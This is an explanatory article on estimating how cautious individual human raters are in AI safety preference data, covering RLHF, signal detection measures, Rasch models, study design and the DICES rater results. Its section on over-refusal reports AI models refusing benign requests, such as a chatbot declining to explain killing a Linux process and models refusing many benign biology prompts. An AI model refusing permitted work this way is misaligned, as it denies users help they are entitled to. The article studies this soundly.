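# Measuring individual raters' risk tolerance in safety preference data

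## Safety preference data and what a rater's risk tolerance is

Developers teach AI chat models what to refuse partly by using human judgements. They pay people, called raters, to read requests and candidate responses and say which are safe, or which of two responses is better. These judgements make up safety preference data. Raters differ in what they consider safe, and a rater's risk tolerance is roughly how much apparent harm he or she will accept.

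*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a scale of harm with requests to a chatbot about locks. At the harmless end is a question about how pin tumbler locks work. At the midpoint is a request for ways to open a basic lock without lock-picks, maybe with everyday items, and at the harmful end is a request to pick a house lock quickly, quietly and without leaving a trace. Two careful raters could both understand the midpoint request and still label it differently. One thinks of people locked out of their own sheds and labels it safe. The other thinks of burglars, notices that the user never mentions owning the lock, and labels it unsafe. A model trained on many labels like the first rater's would learn to answer when the most likely reading is innocent, while a model trained on labels like the second rater's would learn to refuse whenever a bad reading is easy to think of.

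The lock question only illustrates the scale; nobody rated it. Li and colleagues had 100 people rate 150 other prompts. One of the prompts raters disagreed on most asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Either a student nurse or someone in danger might ask that.

### From labels to behaviour

The standard way to train a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a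 second model that scores any response by how much the contractors would like it. In the last stage, the main model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the contractors' views about risk could affect it only through the reward model and the earlier training on their example answers.

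Safety judgements come in several formats. The simplest is a label of safe or unsafe, which developers use in training and evaluation. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat each rater as a function that takes a text and returns 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.

Other raters give a score on an ordered scale. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a 1–7 scoring rule for a request that the model should refuse outright. A short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, each fault, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the score by a point, and a response with disallowed content scores 1.

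Most preference training uses comparisons, in which a rater says which of two responses is better and often by how much. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often keep only the winner, even when raters used an eight-point scale. Llama 2 was an exception because Meta accounted for the strength of the preference when training its reward model. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing a prompt's top-rated response with a lower-rated one.

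How clearly a rater's caution shows depends on the format of the data. Caution can settle a safe/unsafe label by itself, and it can raise or lower a score. In a comparison, it shows only if the two responses differ in how much risky information they provide. A choice between an answer to the lock question and a refusal reveals a good deal about caution, but a choice between two full answers reveals almost nothing. Even when caution does show, the choice also reflects everything else the rater wants. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A rater who puts referral to experts first will prefer the response that sends the user to a doctor, while one who puts calming the patient first will prefer a reassuring response.

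A reward model turns comparisons into scores through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If raters preferred the refusal in seven of ten comparisons on requests like the lock question, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85 in favour of refusing. The formula has no term for who made each choice, so seven cautious raters and three relaxed ones produce the same gap as ten raters who each lean slightly towards refusal. The final stage of training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring response. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences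 of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal declines to do what the user asked, but what counts as one is not always clear. Mu and colleagues distinguish a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says the model can't comply, from a soft refusal, which also declines but responds to the user's situation, for instance by acknowledging the distress behind a question about self-harm. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places "safe partial compliance", in which the model leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest, between direct refusal and full compliance. Counting partial help as refusal makes a model look more cautious.

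Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should answer under the applicable policy. Lambert reproduces an early example in which a chatbot refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, saying that it is wrong to intentionally harm a life form. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of safe prompts that look unsafe, traced such failures to oversensitivity to particular words.

Refusals have since become less prominent, though their frequency depends heavily on what people ask. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and two comparable models refused 2.7% and 4.3%. Refusal rates are much higher for biology requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20.0% of benign biological research prompts, and three models refused more than half.

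Whether a prompt in these figures counts as benign depends on the standard used. The Beam report does not treat zero as the expected rate, because some of its prompts may count as harmful under some safety policies. For the test set in *FalseReject*, human raters decided which alarming-looking prompts a model could safely answer given enough context. A more cautious panel would presumably have kept fewer of them, so raters' caution can affect the test for over-refusal as well as the model being tested.

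Some over-refusals have causes other than the raters. Lambert points to the developer's standing instructions to a deployed model, separate filters that intercept requests before the model sees them, and the balance between safety and usefulness that the developer chose in its guidelines. Over-refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that cautious people labelled a model's data.

### Threshold, skill and the taste for gambles

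Picture requests on a line from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Somewhere on it each rater switches from "safe" to "unsafe". That point is the rater's threshold, and risk tolerance is its position. A cautious rater has a low threshold and flags things early. A tolerant one has a high threshold. (One point per rater is a simplification, since somebody may be strict about weapons and easygoing about drugs.)

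The threshold is separate from skill, which is how well a rater's sense of harm tracks the real thing. An invented example makes the difference visible. Three raters each judge 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests:

| Rater | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 20 | 78 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 78 |
| C | 35 | 15 | 70 |

A and B are equally accurate. A flags more than twice as many requests as B because A's threshold is lower, and if A became more tolerant, A's record would resemble B's. C flags exactly half the requests, so leans neither way, but is less accurate than A or B. If perceived harm follows a bell curve within each group, as is usually assumed, C would have to flag about 38 of the harmless requests to catch 48 of the harmful ones. More practice or better information might make C more accurate, but it wouldn't specifically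 address the gap between A and B.

Counting correct answers requires an answer key, and an undisputed one is hard to find for borderline requests. The ratings in *PluriHarms* partly address this problem. Li and colleagues included three unmistakably harmful prompts and three unmistakably benign ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave the harmful prompts an average of 92 and the benign ones an average of 7. Their ratings diverged on prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One would expect this pattern if raters can all tell harmful from harmless but disagree about where harm begins. The pattern doesn't prove this, because six easy items cannot rank people by skill, the researchers had already dropped eight participants who failed attention checks, and a score on a sliding scale is not a decision to refuse.

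Economists usually use "risk tolerance" differently, to mean a willingness to gamble. Someone who takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 is risk-averse, because the flip is worth $50 on average. Raters of safety data face no such choice, since they bear none of the consequences and aren't told the odds. A rater can also be very cautious without being averse to gambles. To minimise expected damage, a rater who thinks helping a burglar is nine times as bad as turning away someone who is locked out should refuse once the chance of a burglar passes 10%. A rater who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until 50%. Two raters who weigh the errors in the same way might still disagree because one of them thinks burglars are more common. A questionnaire about lotteries doesn't measure how raters weigh these errors or how common they think burglars are, so its results cannot stand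 in for a measurement of the threshold.

### Applying a policy or reporting a view

Whether a low threshold is a fault depends on what the developer asked the rater to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, while in descriptive labelling they report their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed survey.

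If a written policy says that general questions about opening locks are fine, a prescriptive rater who flags the lock question has made a mistake, which a supervisor can count and correct. A descriptive rater who flags it has reported what they personally find objectionable, so correcting that label would falsify the data. Disagreement among prescriptive raters signals that someone misapplied the policy or that the policy is inadequate, whereas disagreement among descriptive raters may be the finding itself, though error can look the same.

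Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement among raters. They randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.20 for raters giving their own view, 0.78 for raters with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 for the control group.

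The control group matters most because its members were told to apply a standard, yet agreed no more than people giving personal opinions. The posts that divided raters were not systematically different between the two groups either. Asking raters to be objective achieved little until they also had detailed guidelines. The posts were tweets rather than chatbot responses, and high agreement shows only that raters apply the same rule, which could still be a bad one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any safety dataset with only a sentence or two of instructions.

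AI safety has clear examples of both aims. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) is prescriptive. Its three experts trained on a detailed taxonomy and judged each response against a written specification. *PluriHarms* is descriptive, because its raters followed their own values. Many datasets are somewhere in between. Oesterling and colleagues note that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, supply safe/unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. In data like these, there is no principled way to tell whether a rater's caution is an error or an opinion.

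Longer guidelines reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a principle such as "avoid harm" does not settle in advance how to weigh it against another principle in a borderline case, so raters fall back on their own judgment. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, some raters favoured responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to a user in another country. The researchers warn that vague instructions like the ones these raters received can also make a model overly cautious.

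A rater's threshold can affect a model's training even when a policy exists, and the ordinary training process doesn't record whose threshold it was. Researchers don't yet know whether they can measure that threshold from the rater's labels, or whether differences between raters persist after thousands of judgements are pooled and change what the finished model refuses. They have studied the labels far more than the models trained on them. If the effect is real, a developer could train the raters, reweight or correct their labels, model each rater separately, or have another AI model do the grading, but would need to know which of these works.

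## Estimating each rater's caution from labels

How often a rater labels items unsafe is a simple but flawed measure of caution. It misleads if raters saw different items, because those given more harmful items will flag more. It also fails to distinguish caution from carelessness. A rater who labels by coin flip flags about half of the items, which looks very cautious if most of them are harmless.

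A usable estimate must therefore account for how harmful the items were. If a trusted expert has labelled them, two short formulas from signal detection theory are enough. If nobody has, a statistical model from educational testing can estimate the items' harm and the raters' caution together. Both methods need labels or scores. Comparisons between two responses provide much less information about caution.

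### Items with reference labels

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1940s and 1950s to study judgements from uncertain evidence, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is real. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a problem in radiology that closely resembles the one with safety raters. In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that some needed less evidence than others before reporting an abnormality.

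The theory assumes that every item gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. Items that violate the policy give stronger impressions on average than benign ones, but the two groups overlap, and the rater flags whatever exceeds his or her threshold. Let H be the share of violating items that the rater flags, and F the share of benign items that the rater flags. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

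The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′, measures skill and is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average violating item and the average benign item as the rater perceives them. The second, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the rater's threshold. If c is negative, the threshold is below the midpoint and the rater flags readily, which in a safety task means the rater is cautious.

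Ana and Ben are two invented raters. Ana flags 90% of the violating items and 30% of the benign ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524, her d′ is 1.81 and her c is −0.38. Ben flags 70% of the violating items and 10% of the benign ones, which gives him the same d′ but a c of +0.38. The two are equally skilled but differ in caution, since Ana leans toward flagging and Ben leans equally far away from it.

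*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes methods from a large technology company, applies the same theory to people who label posts as bullying. It also converts the result into a statement about how the rater weighs errors. Suppose that a rater sets the threshold so as to minimise the total cost of mistakes, and that a share p of the items are violating. Written in terms of d′ and c, the cost of missing a violation relative to the cost of wrongly flagging a benign item is

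(1 − p)/p × e^(−d′c).

If half the items are violations, Ana behaves as if missing a violation were about twice as bad as wrongly flagging a benign item, and Ben as if it were about half as bad. If only 10% of the items are violations, the same flagging rates imply ratios of about 18 for Ana and 4.5 for Ben. Raters usually don't know how common violations are, so these ratios depend on a guess about how common raters expected them to be. Calculating c doesn't require that guess, so c is safer to report.

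According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is free of the rater's bias only if the impressions follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. Safe/unsafe labels are not enough to check this, but scores on a graded scale are, because each cut-off gives another pair of H and F to compare.

The mix of items also affects the estimate. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that the method gives wrong answers for a set containing obvious violations, obviously benign posts and ambiguous ones, since two bell curves can't describe three clusters. Suppose someone doubles Ana's test set by adding equal numbers of obviously harmful and obviously harmless items, and she gets all of them right. Her rates become 95% and 15%, her d′ rises to 2.68, and her c shrinks to −0.30, although Ana hasn't changed. Values of c are therefore comparable only between raters who labelled the same items, or at least a similar mix.

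Small samples also make c harder to estimate. A rater who flags every violating item has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged items in each group and 1 to the group's total. With this correction, a rater who flagged all 20 violating items and 4 of 20 benign ones gets a c of −0.59. By the usual approximation, Ana's c has a standard error of about 0.15 if she labelled 50 items of each kind, and about 0.08 if she labelled 200 of each. Fifty of each would be more than enough to tell her from Ben, but not enough to tell her from a colleague whose true c is −0.2.

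A deeper limitation is that the reference labels have their own threshold. In *Fairness On The Ground*, they come from an expert in applying the written policy. A stricter expert would move borderline items from the benign group to the violating one. Every rater's H and F would then fall, every c would rise, and the whole panel would look more tolerant. So c measures a rater's caution relative to that of the person who set the labels. A developer wants this comparison if the labels represent its policy, but it makes little sense for raters who were asked for their own views.

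A rater's c also describes their behavior in a particular study, not a stable psychological trait. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* calculates d′ and c for individual examiners reading scans and interprets c this way. Instructions can change c. For example, Stanislaw and Todorov report that different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty from innocent defendants.

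Language models behave similarly. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated a refusal as a flag and calculated d′ and c for 13 models under eight kinds of standing instruction. The average c was 0.30 when the instructions stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 when they stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The instructions had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′. Three of the models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests, so their individual values are rough. If human raters respond in the same way, an estimate of c applies to a rater under a particular set of instructions and must be redone when the guidelines change.

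### Items without reference labels

Many safety datasets have no answer key, and a dataset of personal opinions can't have one. Examination boards have a version of this problem when different examiners mark different essays and nobody knows what each essay really deserves. One of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people who score AI outputs, using the formula

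log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives an output the score k and not the score just below it, for example a 4 and not a 3. Log-odds translate into probabilities just as score gaps do in the Bradley–Terry formula, so 0 means 50% and 1 means 73%. The terms on the right are as follows:

- θ is the quality of the output. If raters are scoring safety, it is how safe the response is.
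- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. High marks for accuracy may be harder to get than high marks for fluency. With only one criterion, this term drops out.
- ρ is the rater's severity. A higher value makes every step up the scale less likely, whatever the rater is scoring.
- τ_k is the extra difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of these, so that the model can represent how people use the scale.

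The last term matters for caution because some raters avoid the ends of a scale. On a scale of harm, these raters look cautious on mild items, which they score higher than other raters do, and tolerant on serious items, which they score lower. In the model, such a rater has widely spaced values of τ_k, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use as a sign that the rater avoids the ends.

A safe/unsafe label has only one step. If "unsafe" counts as the higher category, and the rater's term has a plus sign so that larger values mean more caution, the model becomes

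log-odds(unsafe) = item harm + rater caution.

Apart from the signs, this is the basic Rasch formula. In an exam, it sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) presents it next to the many-facet version.

Suppose that Ana's caution is +1 and Ben's is −1 on this new scale. Ana flags a borderline item, with a harm of 0, 73% of the time, and Ben flags it 27% of the time. For an item with a harm of 3, their rates are 98% and 88%. The difference in log-odds is 2 for both items, but the difference in rates is 46 percentage points on the borderline item and only 10 on the harmful one. On an item with a harm of −3, the gap is again 10 points. A test set full of easy items would therefore make Ana and Ben look almost the same.

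An analyst can estimate caution without knowing how harmful the items are. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label the same items. Under the model, the probability that only Ana flags an item is e^(h+1), and the probability that only Ben flags it is e^(h−1), each divided by the same quantity, where h is the item's harm. The ratio between these probabilities is e², or about 7.4, for every item, because h cancels. The analyst can therefore ignore the items on which they agree and count the items that only one of them flagged. If Ana alone flagged 37 items and Ben alone flagged 5, the estimated difference in caution is the natural logarithm of 37/5, which is 2.0.

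These estimates only give the differences between raters. Adding 1 to every rater's caution and subtracting 1 from every item's harm would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Winsteps' *Frame of reference*, a page from the manual for the Rasch program Facets, describes fixing the zero for every set of terms except one, whose zero the data then determine. In safety work, the usual choice would presumably be to set the average rater's caution to zero. An estimate of +1 then means that a rater is more cautious than the panel's average. The estimates can't show whether the entire panel is far too cautious. To find that out, a developer needs at least some items with trusted labels.

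The standard model also has no term for skill. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it assumes all raters are equally consistent. A rater who labels by coin flip would therefore get a high caution estimate on a set where most people flag 20% of items, and a low one on a set where most people flag 80%. Generalised versions of the model let raters differ in consistency as well as severity, but they have more terms to estimate.

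Mignemi and colleagues also doubt that severity is constant. It may vary with what the rater is judging, or change during a session through practice and fatigue, and a rater may score one case by contrast with the one before. Their own model allows for most of this. For safety data, the simplest first step would be to estimate each rater's caution separately by topic.

The model also assumes that labels are independent once it accounts for harm and caution. *Violation of conditional independence in the many-facets Rasch model* (2021) constructs cases where this fails, including one in which a score depends on an earlier score. A safety dataset with ten rewordings of one dangerous request is likely to have this problem. A rater who decides that the request is acceptable will probably pass all ten, and the model will count that one decision as ten pieces of evidence.

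Analysts can catch some of these failures by comparing each rating with the one the fitted model predicts. Cong and colleagues did this for eight people who rated 1,600 news summaries. The standardised errors had a mean of almost exactly 0 and a standard deviation of 1.02, close to the 1 expected if the model fits. Overall figures like these can hide one rater whom the model fits badly, so analysts also need to check each rater's errors separately. A rater with large errors in both directions is probably inconsistent, and their caution estimate isn't very informative.

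### The sign of "severity"

"Severity" can mean opposite things in different papers, so anyone comparing published estimates has to check what a high score means in each. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use higher severity for harsher raters, who give lower quality scores. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a nearly identical formula for hate speech, with the same minus sign in front of severity, but a high score in its data means a more hateful comment. A rater with high severity in that paper is therefore less likely to call a comment hateful, which makes them tolerant rather than harsh.

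The Facets software lets a higher rater value mean either more severe or more lenient. Linacre's *Negatively-oriented facet* explains that, by convention, a higher value means a more severe rater in educational measurement and a more lenient one in health care. Another page of the Facets manual, Winsteps' *Positively-oriented facet = 1*, notes that high average ratings indicate lenience when judges score examinees but strictness when they set a pass mark. Rating the harm of a prompt is more like setting a pass mark, because stricter people give higher numbers.

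| Measure | What a high score or a flag means | A rater with a positive value is |
|---|---|---|
| c in signal detection | Violating | Tolerant |
| Rater caution in the yes/no model | Unsafe | Cautious |
| Severity in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | Better response | Cautious, if the raters score safety |
| Severity in Sachdeva and Boudol | More hateful comment | Tolerant |
| Health-care convention in Linacre | Better result for the patient | Tolerant, if the raters score safety |

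Stanislaw and Todorov report that some authors leave out the minus sign in the signal detection measure c, which reverses its meaning. The term "liberal" can also be confusing here, because a liberal criterion is one that produces many flags. A very cautious safety rater is therefore liberal, and Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise describe models that refuse more as having a more liberal refusal criterion. The quickest way to check the scale's direction is to find the rater who flagged the most items in a shared set and see which end of the list that person is on.

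### The data that the estimates need

All of these methods require a record of who gave each label, because a rater's caution can't be recovered once ratings are merged into one label. A code such as "rater 17" is enough if it stays with the same person across items, so names need not be published. Many datasets lack even these codes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard practice is to collect three to five ratings per item without persistent identifiers, and that dataset creators commonly merge the ratings into one label before release.

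Without reference labels, the sets of items that raters label also have to overlap. Suppose Ana and Ben label one batch of prompts and flag 40% of it, while two other people label a different batch and flag 20%. Ana and Ben may be more cautious, or they may have had more harmful prompts. If the batches share no items or raters, more labels of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish similarly point out that collecting several ratings per item doesn't help if separate groups of raters never score the same things.

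The cleanest solution is a fully crossed design, in which every rater judges every item. DICES-350 is a rare example, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Full crossing quickly becomes expensive, since 100 raters judging 10,000 items would have to produce a million labels.

The same project needs fewer labels if all raters judge a shared subset, called a linkage set, and divide up the rest. With a linkage set of 150 items and one label for each of the other 9,850, it needs 24,850 labels. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large linkage set that covers the full range of scores. Less systematic overlap can also be enough. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed data in which 15 raters scored AI-written news summaries. Many summaries had scores from only one rater, but the raters overlapped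 enough on others for the researchers to fit the model.

How many items each rater needs depends mostly on how borderline the items are, because a label gives the most information about a rater when it is hard to predict. If the items' harm is already known, estimating Ana's caution with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 items with a harm of 0, or about 1,400 items with a harm of 3. A linkage set for safe/unsafe labels should therefore consist mostly of borderline cases, with a few obvious ones to catch people who aren't paying attention. Scores on a longer scale carry more information than yes/no labels. In a worked example in *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, the documentation for a package in the statistical language R, raters with 240 scores each on a four-point scale had standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.10. With 240 yes/no labels, the standard error would be about 0.13 even if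 every item were perfectly borderline for the rater.

Labels from one person share that person's caution, so they aren't independent. This matters even to people who have no interest in individual raters. If raters' flagging rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average flagging rate of a five-person panel will typically be off by about 4.5 points because of who happened to be on it. Labelling more items doesn't reduce this error, but with 40 people it falls to about 1.6 points. A statistical test that treats all labels as independent ignores this error and makes results look more certain than they are.

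Pandita and colleagues measured the effect with simulations based on real ratings. They sampled human ratings to serve as the standard, then created two artificial models. Model A's ratings were a fresh sample from the same human data, and Model B's were similar except that the researchers randomly altered a fraction of them. A good test should find that Model A is better. The researchers calculated p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that brought the p-value below 0.05.

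They did this either by drawing raters afresh for every item, which ignores raters' identities, or by keeping each sampled rater's labels together across items. For a dataset of toxic comments, where each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 comments, they kept the raters together within batches. The results below are for a model B with 30% of its ratings altered.

| Data and measure | Identity ignored | Identity kept |
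|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, accuracy of the majority label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.019 | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.045 |
| DICES-350, average error in the spread of labels | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.020 | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item, p = 0.032 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy of the majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.035 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.009 |
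| Toxic comments, average error in the spread of labels | 500 ratings, 9 per item, p = 0.011 | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item, p = 0.034 |

Ignoring rater identity more than halved the p-value for accuracy on DICES-350. It also made 500 toxicity ratings seem sufficient, when the test that kept identity needed 2,500. These multiples are approximate because the researchers tried only certain budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, for example. With a smaller difference between the models (20% of ratings altered), the accuracy test on DICES-350 reached significance with 25,000 ratings when it ignored identity, but did not reach it even with 50,000 when it kept identity.

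These tests compare models and don't estimate any rater's caution. The gap between the two columns could come from any habit that a rater carries from item to item, including a tendency to use the middle of the scale. Still, the results indicate that such habits are strong enough in DICES-350, a set of safety ratings, to change a conclusion. They also suggest that three to five raters per item is often too few. On DICES-350, the best designs for the measures in the table used 40 to 100 raters per item.

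### What comparisons reveal

Pairwise comparisons are harder to use, because a rater's general harshness cancels out. Suppose that a rater privately gives each response a score:

score = helpfulness − w × harm + b.

Here b is the rater's tendency to score everything high or low, and w is the weight that he or she gives to harm relative to helpfulness. The Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use depends only on the difference between two scores. For responses A and B, that difference is

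(helpfulness of A − helpfulness of B) − w × (harm of A − harm of B).

The constant b is in both scores, so subtraction removes it. Taking three points off every response doesn't change a rater's choices. A penalty for the prompt itself also cancels if it applies equally to every response. If a rater finds a question about opening locks suspicious and marks down every answer equally, we can't tell from the comparisons.

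Stanislaw and Todorov also conclude that forced-choice experiments, in which people see several stimuli and pick out the signal, can measure only skill, because people compare the stimuli with one another and not with a threshold. People in those experiments judge just one quality, whereas a safety comparison usually involves two, so caution can still affect the choice through w, the trade-off between the two qualities.

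The table gives the probability that a rater picks response A for three invented pairs.

| How A differs from B | Rater with w = 1 | Rater with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful by 2, more harmful by 1.5 | 62% | 27% |
| More helpful by 1, equally harmful | 73% | 73% |
| More helpful by 2, less harmful by 1.5 | 97% | 99% |

Comparisons clearly distinguish cautious raters from risk-tolerant ones only when one response is more helpful and the other is safer. When one response is better in both respects, nearly everyone picks it. Even thousands of comparisons from each rater could therefore provide little information about caution if few of them involve this trade-off.

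To estimate w, a researcher would have to design comparisons that involve a trade-off between helpfulness and harm. All raters would judge the same pairs in random order. The responses to a single prompt might range from a flat refusal, through safe partial help, to full instructions, so that the researcher can see where each rater's preference switches. Other people would score every response beforehand for helpfulness and harm, on separate scales. If the raters scored the responses themselves, their caution would affect the scores as well as their choices.

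Some pairs should differ in helpfulness alone. These pairs can't be used to measure w directly, but they show how strongly a rater reacts to any difference. Without them, the researcher could mistake a rater who reacts strongly to everything for one who cares especially about harm. The researcher would then fit a logistic regression with two coefficients per rater, one for the difference in helpfulness and one for the difference in harm. Dividing the harm coefficient, without its minus sign, by the helpfulness coefficient gives w. If everything except w were known, about 50 pairs like the one in the table's top row would be enough to estimate w with a standard error of 0.2, but a real study would need more.

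The estimate would still combine how much harm a rater sees in a response with how much weight the rater gives to harm. A rater who sees twice the usual harm and gives it the usual weight makes the same choices as one who sees the usual harm and gives it twice the weight. Separating the two would require asking raters another question, such as how likely they think it is that the person making the request means harm.

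If a developer only wants to find the cautious raters, it would be simpler to ask after each comparison whether either response is unsafe. Unlike the comparison, the answer depends on the rater's threshold, and the developer can analyze the answers with the yes/no Rasch model.

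## How much raters differ, and which traits predict it

Raters differ a great deal in how cautiously they judge the same items, and traits such as age, race and education explain less than half of the difference. The evidence comes from a few datasets with many raters per item.

### The spread among raters in DICES

The most informative of these datasets is DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). It has two parts and is built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last turn.

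| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 93 in India, 80 in the US | 123 in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70, with each rater seeing a subset | 123, with every rater seeing everything |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters later removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |

Of the 16 safety questions in DICES-350, eight were about harmful content, four were about unfair bias, and the other four covered misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters answered yes, no or unsure, and a single yes made the overall rating unsafe. Of the 36,400 ratings left after the removals, 33% were unsafe, 6% unsure and the rest safe.

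The single-yes rule can turn a small difference in caution into a large one. If a rater's answers to the 16 questions were independent, someone who said yes to each question 2.5% of the time would flag a third of the conversations, while someone who said yes 5% of the time would flag 56%. Real answers are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but unsafe rates from DICES still aren't comparable with rates from a study that asks one question.

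Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, estimated how much raters differ, using 252 raters from both parts. Their simplest model is a close relative of the yes/no Rasch model:

perceived harm = conversation effect + rater effect + noise.

The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A rater says "unsafe" if the sum is above one cut-off, "safe" if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" in between. The rater effect represents the rater's caution, and raters with higher values flag more often.

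The standard deviation was 0.85 for raters and 0.89 for conversations. (These are the natural logs of the published figures, 2.33 and 2.44.) So the ratings depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. The model's estimates imply that a typical rater would flag 24% of the conversations, a rater one standard deviation more cautious would flag 47%, and one equally more tolerant would flag 9%. About a third of raters would fall outside the range from 9% to 47%.

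The researchers collected the data in three rounds with mostly different people, and differences between rounds may have inflated this spread. They also removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, which may have narrowed it. Most of those raters were probably careless, but someone who sincerely found everything unsafe would have looked the same.

Homan and colleagues also let raters differ in how strongly they responded to severity as judged by experts. Raters varied in this response, but its strength was almost uncorrelated with their general tendency to flag (about 0.01, 95% interval −0.30 to 0.33). This is some evidence that caution and sensitivity to harm are separate characteristics, as signal detection theory assumes.

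Trust and safety experts had a lower threshold than the crowd for calling a conversation unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues compared the expert label with the crowd's majority vote on DICES-350 and found that the two disagreed on 34% of conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Most of the crowd would therefore look tolerant if raters were measured against the experts.

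### Demographic groups in DICES

Homan and colleagues then added race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection to the model. Raters with the same recorded traits still differed, with a standard deviation of 0.90. With this figure, the gap between two groups can be converted into the chance that a random member of the first is more cautious than a random member of the second, if they are alike in the other recorded traits. The last column below gives this chance, and 50% would mean that knowing the group doesn't help predict who is more cautious.

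| Groups compared | Gap in average caution | Chance that the first rater is more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White | 1.12 | 81% |
| Indigenous and White | 0.82 | 74% |
| Latine and White | 0.25 | 58% |
| Women and men | 0.22 | 57% |
| Black and White | 0.13 | 54% |
| East Asian and White | −0.64 | 31% |

For the three smallest gaps, the 95% intervals include zero. The Indigenous estimate comes from only ten people.

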